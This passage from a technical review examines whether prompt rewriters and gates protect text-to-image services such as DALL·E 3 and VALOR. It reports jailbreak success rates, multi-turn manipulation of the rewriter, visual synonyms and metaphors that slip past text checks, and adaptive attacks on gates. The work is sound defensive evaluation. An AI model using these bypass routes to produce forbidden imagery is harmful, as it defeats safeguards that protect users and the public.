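| Words rendered, CVTG-2K | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| CLIP score, TextInVision | 0.371 | 0.372 |
| CLIP score, CVTG-2K | 0.348 | 0.340 |

Masking stopped a third of the leakage but made the lettering modestly worse. The decline was largest on CVTG-2K, where a prompt can contain several pieces of text. The first row counts images in which the intended content appeared, rather than images that a safety classifier would flag, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the rewriting test.

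A leakage rate of 65% is still far too high for masking to be the only safeguard, and Li and colleagues call the method preliminary. They tested it only on FLUX-2-dev, and they say future versions should avoid grid-like artifacts and distorted letters. An attacker who chose prompts to get around the masking would probably raise the leakage rate above 65%. Masking also requires access to the generator's internals. Model developers and anyone running a downloadable model have that access, but a company that rents a generator through an API does not.

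### A rewriter that knows about leakage

The second remedy needs no such access. The researchers gave Qwen3-30B the usual rewriting instruction and also told it to ignore the meaning of the rendered text. The model partly complied, and words from the sign appeared in the scene description in 47.5% of the prompts, down from 77.5%. The share of unsafe images fell much less, from 80.4% to 72.5%.

That is only slightly below the 74.2% without any rewriting, so the added instruction did little more than undo the harm Qwen3-30B had caused. This is roughly what one would expect, because content can get from the sign to the scene through either the rewriter's description or the generator's own reading of the quoted words. Telling the rewriter to ignore the words helps only with the first, since the words still reach the generator unchanged. GPT-5.4 did far better with the ordinary instruction, at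 52.5%, but the researchers did not test it with the added one.

To deal with the second way, a rewriter would have to pay more attention to what the words mean. It could judge the text on a sign as if it were a request for a scene, and replace the text or refuse if that scene would be forbidden. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule. It would break the promise to reproduce the user's text exactly, and it would affect some users who have good reasons for their wording. For example, a school's request for a poster saying "No knives on school grounds" is harmless, but the poster has to name what it prohibits, and a generator may respond by drawing a knife.

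## How far jailbreaks built for earlier systems carry over

A rewriter usually keeps text meant to appear in the image but restates the rest of the prompt. This should matter for older jailbreaks, since many researchers developed them on generators such as Stable Diffusion, which received the user's exact words. Some need an exact string of characters, while others express their meaning in ordinary language. On services with a chat model, an attacker might also influence the rewriter through conversation.

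### Exact strings

Some attacks use made-up words that a particular text encoder places close to a forbidden subject. A blocklist has no entry for such a word, and a person reading the word would see nothing wrong with it.

Rewriting the prompt should defeat this kind of attack, because a rewriter tends to drop or replace nonsense words. Even if the rewriter kept the word, it would change the surrounding text, which can change how the encoder treats the word. The attack may also fail even without rewriting, because a newer generator may have a different text encoder.

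There is little evidence on how well jailbreaks built for earlier systems work against prompt rewriting, so this section relies mostly on reasoning. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that DALL·E 3's automatic rewriting made its string-based attack harder to transfer, but shows two examples that worked. *PromptGuard*'s tests of POSI, a prompt rewriter, are more informative because they put it in front of an unchanged generator. As expected, POSI worked better against made-up words than against natural ones, but it left far too many unsafe images to have fully destroyed the attacks with made-up words. The rest of an attack prompt can also suggest forbidden content, and a rewriter may keep that part.

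### Ordinary language

Rewriting does much less to weaken an attack in ordinary language, because a faithful restatement should preserve the forbidden meaning and may even strengthen it by adding details that fit. To stop the attack, the rewriter has to depart from the request deliberately, so the safeguard depends on the rewriter's judgement and instructions.

The study of copyrighted characters supports this, since about half of the characters that appeared without safeguards still appeared after rewriting. The result may not apply equally to other forbidden content, though, because a name is easier to define and remove than a violent or sexual theme.

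Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an old version of Stable Diffusion with filters but no rewriter. MMA-Diffusion, which uses made-up words, often got past the blocklist but did worst against the prompt classifier. The classifier was weaker against attacks in which a language model writes the prompt, such as *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (2023). Like the classifier, a rewriter works with the meaning of a prompt, so it probably has similar strengths and weaknesses.

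### Conversation with the rewriter

Stable Diffusion takes one prompt at a time, so it can't be attacked through a conversation. In ChatGPT, the language model that writes the image prompt also receives the earlier messages. If those messages change how it interprets the request or its own rules, it may write the forbidden prompt itself. Rewriting the request then offers no protection, because the attack acts on the model that does the rewriting.

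According to a figure caption in OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3, a harmless request for two people holding signs can bypass the rewriter's diversity rules "via the chat context". The caption doesn't give a rate, and the example concerns the variety of people in a picture rather than forbidden content, but it shows that context can stop the rewriter from applying a rule. OpenAI seems to have expected users to try to influence the rewriter directly, since GPT-4's instructions told it to replace people's names even if the user asked for an unchanged prompt.

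*Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) reports that requests spread over several turns can get past moderation in both text and image systems, and calls for safeguards that track the whole conversation. A longer conversation can also help the defence, because it gives the chat model more evidence of what the user wants. An operator could show the rewriter only the latest message, but the rewriter could not then handle requests that depend on earlier messages, such as "Add a walrus".

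### Earlier attacks rerun on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues at the company White Circle provide the best measurements of older attacks. They reproduced three attacks on the systems where the attacks' developers had reported results, then tried them on DALL·E 3. The table gives attack success rates. "Steered Stable Diffusion" is Stable Diffusion with a strong setting of Schramowski and colleagues' steering method.

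| Method | Original target | Reported by its developers | Reproduced | On DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Steered Stable Diffusion | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | Steered Stable Diffusion | 96% | 92% | 0% |

The high success rates on the original targets suggest that the reproductions worked. On DALL·E 3, neither human reviewers nor the methods' own judges found any successes. The SneakyPrompt test drew on a collection of about 200 prompts. If the researchers used all of them, finding no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%.

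SneakyPrompt's result fits the reasoning about exact strings. PGJ's result is harder to explain, because Zhang and colleagues class it among the attacks written by a language model, and its wording should survive a faithful restatement. DALL·E 3's rewriter may have recognised the forbidden meaning, or another safeguard may have blocked the prompts. The reproduction may also have been weaker than the original, because Kharlapenko and colleagues used other prompts and a different language model. PGJ's prompts were not public, and GPT-4, which the original method used for rewording, now refused the task.

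Several other methods also did badly:

- GhostPrompt scored 0% on DALL·E 3 according to the researchers' automatic judge.
- Prompts released with DREAM, which its developers had made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filters, succeeded 0.8% of the time on DALL·E 3 by the same judge and never on GPT-Image-2. The researchers tried 2,048 of them.
- JANUS worked on a local generator with permissive moderation but failed on DALL·E 3. Its code was not available, so this was the researchers' own version.

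RPG-RT, which trains a language model to attack a particular service, had a reported success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. In the new run, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts (52%) according to NudeNet, the detector that had guided its training. The calibrated judge counted only three of the 990 images (0.3%) as successes. Part of this drop comes from counting images instead of prompts, since three images can come from at most three of the 33 prompts (9%). Most of it comes from the change of judge, because RPG-RT had learned to produce images that NudeNet flagged but that were rarely real violations.

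The comparison between methods covers only nudity, which services consistently forbid and probably guard against more closely than most other subjects, so it does not show whether older attacks also fail for violence or hate. Kharlapenko and colleagues also had a reason to want low scores for the older methods, because their paper presents a rival attack. The human review only partly addresses this concern, because the reviewers were on the research team.

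### Results on current generators

The researchers' own attack, RISE, produces prompts in ordinary language and adapts them to each service. The table gives the estimated percentage of prompts that produced at least one violation in three images.

| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Self-injury | 0.9 | 47.0 | 11.2 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
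| Hate | 32.9 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| Suicide | 10.1 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

People checked the nudity results and the self-injury results on DALL·E 3. For the other results, the researchers multiplied the automatic judge's rate by its precision on a human-labelled sample. The nudity figures come from the most successful stage of the attack. The researchers also used a different language model to write the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3, so comparisons between the columns are only rough.

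These services were still vulnerable even though older attacks failed. An attacker who adapted to DALL·E 3 obtained nudity from about one prompt in eight, while the older methods in the table obtained none. GPT-Image-2 resisted nudity better than DALL·E 3 but did worse on violence and self-injury. The figures don't show whether rewriting contributed to these results, especially since it is unclear whether OpenAI rewrites prompts that developers send directly to GPT-Image-2.

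### Papers that report success

Other papers report considerable success against DALL·E 3. *HTS-Attack* (2024) reports higher success than the earlier methods it compared, based on 25 prompts with five attempts each. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) also reports better results than earlier methods, using ten prompts per category. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) tested 30 prompts and reports success rates of 37% and 60%, apparently for one and four images per prompt respectively.

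Small samples explain only part of the disagreement with Kharlapenko and colleagues. For 11 successes in 30 prompts (37%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 54%. This interval is too wide to rank similar methods, but even its lower end is far from zero.

The definition of success probably matters more. Some of these papers also report a "bypass rate", the share of attempts for which DALL·E 3 returned any image. This measure suits filters but not rewriters, because a rewriter could remove all forbidden content and the service could still have a bypass rate of 100%. In the test with 30 prompts, an older attack had a bypass rate of 93%, but MHSC classified an image as unsafe for only 37% of its prompts.

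Changing the judge to Q16 raised that 37% to 53%. When Kharlapenko and colleagues compared Q16 with human labels on DALL·E 3 images, its precision was 0.27 for nudity and 0.24 for graphic violence, so roughly three out of four images it flagged were not clear violations. Precision depends on the mix of images, so dividing the published rates by four would not reliably correct them. But most of the successes counted using Q16 could be false alarms.

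The older attack also matched the new method's 37% on MHSC's count. Both attacks may have transferred to DALL·E 3, or the underlying prompts may often have produced images that MHSC would flag without any attack. Running the unmodified prompts through the same service and judge would distinguish between these explanations.

The service may also have changed. Kharlapenko and colleagues published their results in September 2026, up to two years after these papers, and say that services often start blocking prompts that once worked. A method could have succeeded in 2024 and failed later, so both results could be right. OpenAI no longer offers DALL·E 3 through its API, so researchers can't rerun the old prompts there to check.

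The highest success rate that Kharlapenko and colleagues cite is 86% on DALL·E 3, for a method called FGPI. This figure is hard to check because FGPI's developers had released neither code nor training data, so Kharlapenko and colleagues could test only their own version of it.

### Five safeguards and one result

Even an accurate jailbreak success rate on DALL·E 3 would not show how well its rewriter works, because rewriting was only one of the service's five safeguards. OpenAI had also removed the most explicit images from the training data, and when a classifier flagged a picture as racy, the system could generate it again while steering away from such content.

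In simplified form, the overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = a \cdot k \cdot g \cdot o$$

Here $a$ is the share of attack prompts that the text filters and the chat model accept, and $k$ is the share of those whose forbidden meaning survives rewriting. The generator draws the forbidden content for a share $g$ of the surviving prompts, and the image classifier lets through a share $o$ of the resulting images. Two invented services show the problem:

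| Service | Accepted ($a$) | Survives rewriting ($k$) | Drawn ($g$) | Passes the image check ($o$) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rewriter, weak filters | 80% | 5% | 80% | 80% | 2.6% |
| Weak rewriter, strong filters | 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 2.6% |

Readers can't tell from the final 2.6% alone which service has the good rewriter. A result of 0% is no clearer, since a single factor of zero is enough to produce it.

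Kharlapenko and colleagues provide direct evidence that moderation alone can reduce an attack's success rate to zero. They attacked a downloadable FLUX model protected by OpenAI's moderation filter. Two trained attacks succeeded on 8.3% and 13.0% of images with a permissive filter setting, but on none when the researchers changed only that setting to a stricter one. The older attacks could therefore have failed on DALL·E 3 even without a good rewriter. When the researchers describe the defences of DALL·E 3 and similar services, they list filters and the generator's training but not rewriting.

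The generator's training can also make a large difference. With no filters in place, 98% of Zhang and colleagues' prompts for explicit pornography produced it in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 21% did in PixArt. PixArt did not refuse or rewrite the other prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers had suppressed such content in the model itself.

We can learn slightly more about the rewriter from a successful attack than from a failed one, because if the service rewrote the prompt and still produced the forbidden image, the rewriter did not prevent it. A 13% success rate therefore means at least 13% of the prompts got past the rewriter, if there was one on that route. The true share could be much higher, because other safeguards may have stopped many prompts that the rewriter let through.

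OpenAI's test with prompts for public figures comes closest to a breakdown by safeguard, but even there the rewriter's contribution is unknown.

### Testing the rewriter alone

To measure a rewriter's contribution, researchers would have to keep the generator and the prompts the same and change only the rewriting. This is now practical with downloadable models that have a rewriter, such as the one described in *Boogu-Image-0.1*. A useful experiment would have at least four conditions:

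| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No rewriter | How well the attack works on this generator |
| A language model that only paraphrases | The effect of restating the prompt |
| A rewriter that adds detail for quality | Whether added detail weakens or strengthens the forbidden meaning |
| A rewriter with safety rules | The further effect of deliberately removing content |

The paraphrasing condition would test the reasoning about exact strings and ordinary language. If that reasoning is right, paraphrasing should stop most attacks that use made-up words and few that use natural ones. *PromptGuard* used versions of SneakyPrompt with each kind of word, and these would be a good starting point. The paraphrasing model would have to be one with little safety training, because otherwise it might tone down the prompts without being told to, as GPT-5.4 apparently did in the rendered-text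 study.

The filters should run in every condition but only record what they would have blocked, because actual blocking would hide what the rewriter let through. The researchers would also need to include the unmodified prompts, produce several rewrites of each prompt because the wording varies, and check the judge against human labels. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 10% to 5% would take roughly 430 prompts per condition if each condition used different prompts, and perhaps fewer if they all used the same ones. The small DALL·E 3 tests in the three papers used 25 or 30 prompts, or ten per category, which is too few to detect such a difference.

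Testing with old prompts would measure only how well existing attacks transfer. To measure resistance to adaptive attacks, the researchers would have to let attackers revise their prompts against each condition, with the same number of tries in each. To measure how earlier messages influence the rewriter, they could send the same final request with and without those messages and compare the rewritten prompts.

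Li and colleagues did part of this plan for rendered text. Replacing the prompts and adding the paraphrasing condition could extend their experiment to the older attacks.

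## Rewriting only the prompts judged risky

An operator can limit the harm that rewriting does to honest requests by adding a gate, which sends risky prompts to the rewriter and the rest straight to the generator. VALOR (Value-Aligned LLM-Overseen Rewriter), which Zhao and colleagues released in November 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, works this way. Unlike POSI, it needs no training, because its rewriter is an ordinary language model with written instructions.

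### Three checks on the prompt

VALOR first applies a blocklist of more than 150 words and phrases. The word check $W(p)$ is true if the prompt $p$ contains any of them.

To catch paraphrases, the meaning check measures the prompt's similarity to a set $U$ of unsafe reference phrases, using a sentence encoder $f$:

$$S(p) = \text{True if } \max_{r \in U} \cos(f(p), f(r)) > 0.32$$

The value check looks for harmless elements that become offensive together. Zhao and colleagues give the example of pole dancing, which may be acceptable at a party but not in a session of congress. The check compares the prompt with a list $L$ of sensitive places and a list $A$ of inappropriate acts, and both similarities must exceed a threshold:

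$$V(p) = \text{True if } \max_{l \in L} \cos(f(p), f(l)) > \tau_v \text{ and } \max_{a \in A} \cos(f(p), f(a)) > \tau_v$$

The threshold $\tau_v$ varies with the context, and the paper gives no number for it.

VALOR treats a prompt as risky if $W(p) \lor S(p) \lor V(p)$ is true, so one positive check is enough. This catches more unsafe prompts, but a false alarm from any check also flags a safe one. Zhao and colleagues put "baby", "knife" and "tutorial" on the blocklist, so many ordinary requests will trigger it. The value check lists schools as places and "party" as an act, so a prompt for a school party could plausibly match both.

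### A request that forbids something

The prompt "naked running is forbidden" fails the word check because "naked" is on the blocklist. VALOR then tests whether a risky prompt prohibits something instead of asking for it. It uses a dependency parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other:

$$I(p) = \mathbf{1}\,[\,\exists\,(v,t) \in G(p) : t \in N \text{ and } \text{obj}(v) \in V_{\text{unsafe}}\,]$$

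$G(p)$ is the parsed sentence, $v$ is a verb, and $t$ is a word attached to that verb and drawn from $N$, a list of terms such as "not" and "banned". The result is 1 if the verb's object is on a list of unsafe things and actions.

The formula, taken literally, doesn't fit this example. The parser identifies "forbidden" as the main verb and "running" as its subject, so the verb has no object. VALOR presumably uses a looser version, but the paper describes it inconsistently. One appendix table describes the test as classification by a language model, and another mentions regular expressions, which match patterns in text.

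The result of the tests determines which instruction the rewriter gets:

| Type of risk | Instruction to the rewriter |
|---|---|
| The prompt prohibits something unsafe | Describe a prohibition sign with a neutral background, bold text and crossed-out symbols |
| Otherwise, it combines a sensitive place with an inappropriate act | Suggest another setting or more respectful behaviour |
| Otherwise, it contains an unsafe word or meaning | Remove the harmful content and use neutral language, artistic expressions or fantasy metaphors |

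For the naked runner, a rewriter that followed the first instruction would describe a sign with a crossed-out figure, which the generator can draw. The bold text could still leak into the scene, as in the rendered-text experiments.

The third instruction has a different weakness. It bans words such as "blood" and "zombie" from the rewritten prompt but recommends metaphors, which can describe the same scene indirectly.

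VALOR accepts a rewritten prompt only if it passes another safety check. Zhao and colleagues don't explain what happens if it fails, and their published algorithm leaves this step out. If an image classifier then finds the generated picture unsafe, VALOR adds a request for an artistic illustration with a safe composition and generates a second image. The algorithm records whether that image is safe but returns it either way.

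### Results on harmful prompts

The table compares VALOR with two other safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE changes the generator itself to erase unwanted subjects. The steering method is the one by Schramowski and colleagues, used at its strongest setting. The 4chan prompts come from posts on that message board.

| Safeguard | Safe images, 4chan | Safe images, sexual I2P | CLIP score, sexual I2P |
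|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 67.9% | 26.7 |
| Steering | 92.2% | 91.8% | 21.8 |
| RECE | 96.2% | 92.9% | 21.1 |
| VALOR | 99.6% | 92.7% | 27.7 |

RECE's lead over VALOR on sexual prompts is negligible, at about two images if Zhao and colleagues made one image for each of I2P's 930 sexual prompts. VALOR did better on two other measures. It removed 95% of what NudeNet flagged, compared with 83% for RECE, and 99% of what Q16 flagged, compared with 60% for RECE.

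Images counted as safe if they passed Stable Diffusion's own image classifier. If VALOR also uses that classifier to decide when to make a second image, it gets to retry when an image fails the test used for scoring, and the other safeguards don't.

VALOR's CLIP score is suspicious because it was higher than the unprotected generator's on prompts whose sexual content VALOR was supposed to remove. Zhao and colleagues may have compared the images with the rewritten prompts instead of the users' original ones.

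The score for harmless photo captions is more useful, because VALOR should leave most of them unchanged. It was 24.65 both with and without VALOR, whereas POSI, which rewrites every prompt, lowered the score in *PromptGuard*'s test.

Zhao and colleagues also report "removal rates" of 98% to 100% across I2P's categories and 99.3% to 100% on prompts from four attack methods. These figures are hard to interpret because the same tables list a removal rate of 34% to 64% on the attacks for unprotected Stable Diffusion, which removes nothing. The numbers are probably shares of safe images, but in that case VALOR's 100% on sexual I2P prompts contradicts the 92.7% in the main comparison.

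A change of generator may explain this. In the paper's detailed results, VALOR reached 100% on those prompts only with PixArt-α, which already produced 93.7% safe images without VALOR. If the attack results also come from PixArt-α, comparing them with results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is unfair.

### What the gate buys

Zhao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time. They used Value-412, their own set of 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places, 63% of which were unsafe. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model rewrote prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

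| Version | False positives | False negatives | Safe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Rewriting every prompt | 100% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Full VALOR | 6.5% | 11.2% | 96.8% |
| Without the word check | 7.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% |
| Without the meaning check | 4.6% | 16.6% | 97.1% |
| Without the value check | 8.5% | 12.7% | 96.1% |

Rewriting every prompt covered all 259 unsafe prompts but also altered the roughly 153 harmless ones. The full system altered only about ten harmless prompts but missed about 29 unsafe ones. That tradeoff looks very good, because the share of safe images was only half a percentage point lower, or about two images if each prompt produced one.

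But the test probably understates the harm from missing risky prompts. Without any safeguard, the classifier judged 91.5% of the images safe, even though most of the prompts broke the rules. Either Stable Diffusion didn't draw the violations or the classifier didn't recognise them, so a missed prompt rarely counted against VALOR. Each miss would do more harm if the prompts reliably produced forbidden images.

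The ablation is too noisy to rank the three checks precisely. VALOR flags a prompt if any one check is positive, so removing a check should never increase false positives. Yet false positives rose when the researchers removed the word check or the value check, so differences of a few prompts are evidently noise. The increase in misses without the meaning check is larger, about 14 prompts, and more credible.

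In another test with the same rewriter and generator, VALOR had no false positives and 11.0% false negatives. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 152 prompts, 61 of them harmless, so the difference from 6.5% may be due to chance.

In ordinary use, the gate should help more, because most requests are harmless. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts were unsafe, rewriting everything would alter 990 harmless prompts. At VALOR's rates, the gate would alter about 64 of those and miss one unsafe prompt.

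Other work supports leaving harmless prompts alone. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmless prompts that image generators refuse because they look dangerous. Rewriting these prompts reduced refusals but often changed their meaning. The rewriters in *SPOT* (2026) and *Boogu-Image-0.1* are both meant to leave prompts alone when they need no change.

A gate still has to trade off missing harmful prompts against flagging harmless ones. Among the systems Cheng and colleagues tested, those that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.90).

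### Delay and small rewriters

Averaged over 20 prompts, VALOR added between 0.575 and 2.54 seconds per prompt. The smallest delay lengthened the average time for Stable Diffusion XL by 11%, from 5.4 to 6.0 seconds, while the largest more than doubled the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 1.8 to 4.3 seconds. The delay would presumably be shorter for a service that rarely has to rewrite prompts.

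Zhao and colleagues tried four language models as rewriters. The smallest, Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, missed up to 33.3% of the unsafe prompts in Intent-452, a set of warnings, prohibitions and other ambiguous requests. The other three missed at most 8%. The language model probably also helps detect unsafe prompts, because the choice of rewriter would not affect misses this much if the gate consisted only of word lists, similarity scores and a parser.

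These misses hardly changed the share of safe images. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, 94.5% were safe with the small rewriter and 94.9% with DeepSeek's, because most prompts in the set produce safe images anyway. The gap was wider on sexual I2P prompts, at 86.7% against 92.7%. The small rewriter was also slower than DeepSeek's on three of the four generators, so its main advantage is that it uses less memory.

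### How a gate can fail under attack

An unsafe prompt that gets past the gate reaches the generator without any rewriting. If the gate misses a share $m$ of attack prompts, the share that produces forbidden images is roughly

$$U = m\,u_0 + (1 - m)\,u_1$$

where $u_0$ is the success rate of prompts that reach the generator unchanged and $u_1$ is that of rewritten prompts. Suppose $u_0$ is 60% and $u_1$ is 5%. Rewriting everything would give 5%, and a gate that missed 11.2% of the prompts would give 11%. If attackers learned to get half of their prompts past the gate, the figure would be 33%, even though the rewriter was as good as before.

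Visual synonyms can get past VALOR's checks because the checks work on the text. A rewriter applied to every prompt might also miss them, but it would at least change the wording.

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, tested a gate against an attack that targets it. Their safeguard adds learned numbers to the encoded prompt, rather than rewriting the prompt, to steer the image away from unsafe content. The gate sets how strongly these numbers are applied, according to how toxic the prompt seems. It helped in normal use, since removing it led to more unsafe images and lowered the CLIP score from 26.3 to 22.6.

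The researchers then altered the encoded prompts so that the gate would misclassify them. Its accuracy on malicious prompts fell from 99.1% to 69.6%, and the share of unsafe images rose from 6.25% to 11.00%. Attacking the learned numbers instead raised that share to only 9.13%, so the gate was the weaker part.

A user who can only type words could not carry out these white-box attacks in this form. But a comparable loss of accuracy might weaken VALOR more. Under attack, Jing and colleagues' gate still applied an average of 59% of the full protection to malicious prompts. VALOR either rewrites a prompt or leaves it alone, so a prompt it misses gets no protection until the image check.

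There is also a theoretical argument against relying on a gate that uses much less computation than the model behind it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some specially constructed language models, every filter much faster than the model fails to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof hides the harmful request in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation to solve, which the model has time for but the filter doesn't. The result depends on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption.

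They prove a related result for filters that modify prompts, but only for limited kinds of edits. The result might not apply to a rewriter free to discard the user's words entirely, but discarding them would mean ignoring the request. Neither result shows that VALOR is easy to bypass, because image generators aren't built to solve such puzzles.

### Static and adaptive tests

Zhao and colleagues present VALOR as robust because of its results on prompts from SneakyPrompt, QF-Attack, MMP-Attack and MMA-Diffusion. This was a static test, meaning the attack prompts didn't change in response to the safeguard. All four methods are older than VALOR, and several rely on odd suffixes or small character changes, which rewriting tends to remove. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well VALOR would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

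Research on language models shows that static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks, can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one, the success rate rose from 2% in a static test to 96%.

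Four of the 12 defenses were detectors, which classify text as safe or unsafe, as a gate does. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked so ordinary that a detector could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

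Those percentages don't apply directly to VALOR. The attackers had large computing budgets and received the detectors' confidence scores, which an image service can hide. They also only had to make a language model write or do something, whereas an attack on VALOR has to get past the gate with a prompt that still makes the generator draw the forbidden content. But the closest evidence from image services also suggests that adaptive attacks are effective. The one by Kharlapenko and colleagues produced nudity on DALL·E 3, where older attacks had almost always failed.

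Developers of image safeguards can run adaptive tests themselves. *AEIOU* (2024), which describes another defence, adapted SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion to target that defence instead of only reusing those attacks' old prompts. VALOR could be tested the same way, and its published word lists, threshold and instructions would make this easier. Such a test should count prompts that pass the gate separately from forbidden images that reach the user, because the remaining steps may still stop an attack that the gate misses.

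## Checking the image and rewriting again

VALOR tries again at most once. Two other systems rely more heavily on checking images. Jeon and colleagues published Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR) at EMNLP in November 2025. SPOT (Selective Prompt Projection) followed in February 2026, and its developers have since revised the results.

### What only the image shows

Visual synonyms such as "red liquid" get through when a rewriter wrongly predicts from the text what the generator will draw. A model that inspects the finished image can look for gore directly instead of predicting it. Jeon and colleagues add that prediction becomes less reliable when a rewriter trained with one generator is used with another.

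A prompt can also look more harmful than the image it produces. SPOT's developers used CoProV2, a collection of prompts that are all unsafe as text, and automatic detectors flagged only 51% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from them. The detectors surely missed some violations, but many of these prompts probably needed no rewriting.

The developers also had a language model score 1,000 CoProV2 prompts from the text alone, and a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, score the resulting images. The scores were clearly related, with a correlation of 0.75. But the vision-language model rejected 21 images from the 50 prompts that looked safest as text. It was a very strict judge, so those 21 images weren't necessarily all forbidden.

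### The loop in IPR

IPR works as follows:

1. The generator makes an image from the user's original prompt.
2. A vision-language model receives the image and decides whether it is safe and fits the request. It either accepts the image, by answering "keep", or writes a new prompt.
3. The generator makes an image from the new prompt, and the process returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model answers "keep" or has made the maximum number of revisions. In the general version, the model $\pi$ writes revision $t$ from all the earlier prompts and images:

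$$p^{(t)} \sim \pi\left(\{p^{(k)}, i^{(k)}\}_{k=0}^{t-1}\right)$$

Jeon and colleagues trained a simpler version that receives only the original prompt $p^{(0)}$ and the latest image $i^{(t-1)}$, so it has no record of which rewrites have already failed. They accept that this may lead to worse decisions in complex cases, but training requires far fewer resources.

With a limit of three revisions, the system can generate up to four images. If the model rejects the first three, the system returns the fourth without checking it.

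### Learning when to stop

The training data started with 3,390 I2P prompts and an image that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each pair and either answered "keep" or wrote a safer prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on these answers. Unlike the paired prompts used for POSI, this dataset includes examples where the prompt is left unchanged.

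Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward $R$ for safety and closeness much like POSI's. The model earns the improvement from one image to the next, plus a bonus for stopping:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(p_0, i') - R(p_0, i) + \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}[p = \text{keep}]\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the original prompt, $i$ the current image and $i'$ the next one. Over several revisions, the intermediate rewards cancel out and leave the difference in reward between the final and first images, so the researchers can train the model one revision at a time. If the model keeps the image, $i'$ equals $i$ and the reward is only $\alpha$, so revising is worthwhile only when the expected improvement exceeds $\alpha$.

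The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3. With up to three revisions, 13% of the images were inappropriate, compared with 29% when $\alpha$ was 0.5 and the model stopped too readily. At 0.1, 16% were inappropriate, although a smaller bonus should encourage more revision. The difference between 13% and 16% may be noise, as each setting had a single training run. Both training stages together took about two and a half hours.

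### Results for IPR

Jeon and colleagues tested IPR on 300 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the percentage of inappropriate images.

| System | All prompts: Q16 or NudeNet | All prompts: MHSC | Sexual prompts: MHSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49 | 25 | 48 |
| POSI | 24 | 13 | 19 |
| IPR, one revision | 18 | 14 | 27 |
| IPR, up to three revisions | 13 | 11 | 19 |

IPR looks much better than POSI in the first column, but Q16, which produced those scores, also supplied IPR's training reward. The two are close when scored by MHSC, a separate classifier. On sexual prompts, IPR did worse than POSI after one revision and matched it only after three, which is consistent with Q16's weakness at detecting nudity.

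The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of checking the image, because IPR also uses a different language model and training data. The extra revisions helped, but they reduced the BLIP score for similarity to the original prompt from 0.233 to 0.212, compared with 0.230 for POSI.

GPT-4.1 also kept the first image in only 8% of cases, although the detectors flagged only about half of the unprotected images. Even with three revisions allowed, it accepted an image in only 15% of cases, so the other 85% ended with an unchecked image. This may be partly because its instructions were to keep an image only if the prompt was also completely safe.

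A 7-billion-parameter version was much better at stopping. It kept the first image in 37% of cases, had accepted one after at most one revision in 78%, and after at most two in 89%. Assuming these shares are cumulative, the average number of images per request was

$$1 + 0.63 + 0.22 + 0.11 \approx 2.0$$

The same calculation gives 3.7 for the smaller model. With the larger one, Q16 or NudeNet flagged slightly more images as inappropriate (16%), but the BLIP score was 0.239. On this evidence, the size of the judge affects the cost more than the safety.

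### The nearest safe prompt

SPOT starts from a definition of the prompt it is looking for. For a prompt $c$, let $u(c)$ be the average risk of the images that the unmodified generator would make from it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the safe set contains every prompt at or below it:

$$C_\tau = \{c : u(c) \le \tau\}$$

The ideal rewrite of a risky prompt is the closest member of this set:

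$$P_\tau(c) = \underset{c' \in C_\tau}{\arg\min}\; d(c, c')$$

*SPOT* calls this step projection, by analogy with finding the nearest point on a surface. The distance $d$ is the angle between the two prompts after a sentence encoder has turned them into numbers:

$$d(c, c') = \arccos\left(\frac{\phi(c) \cdot \phi(c')}{\|\phi(c)\|\,\|\phi(c')\|}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. A prompt that is already safe is at distance zero from itself, so it stays as it is.

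The developers also prove a lower limit on how much any safeguard must change the generator's output. They measure change by total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems assign to any set of images. To bring the average risk down to $\tau$, the change must satisfy

$$\text{TV} \ge u(c) - \tau$$

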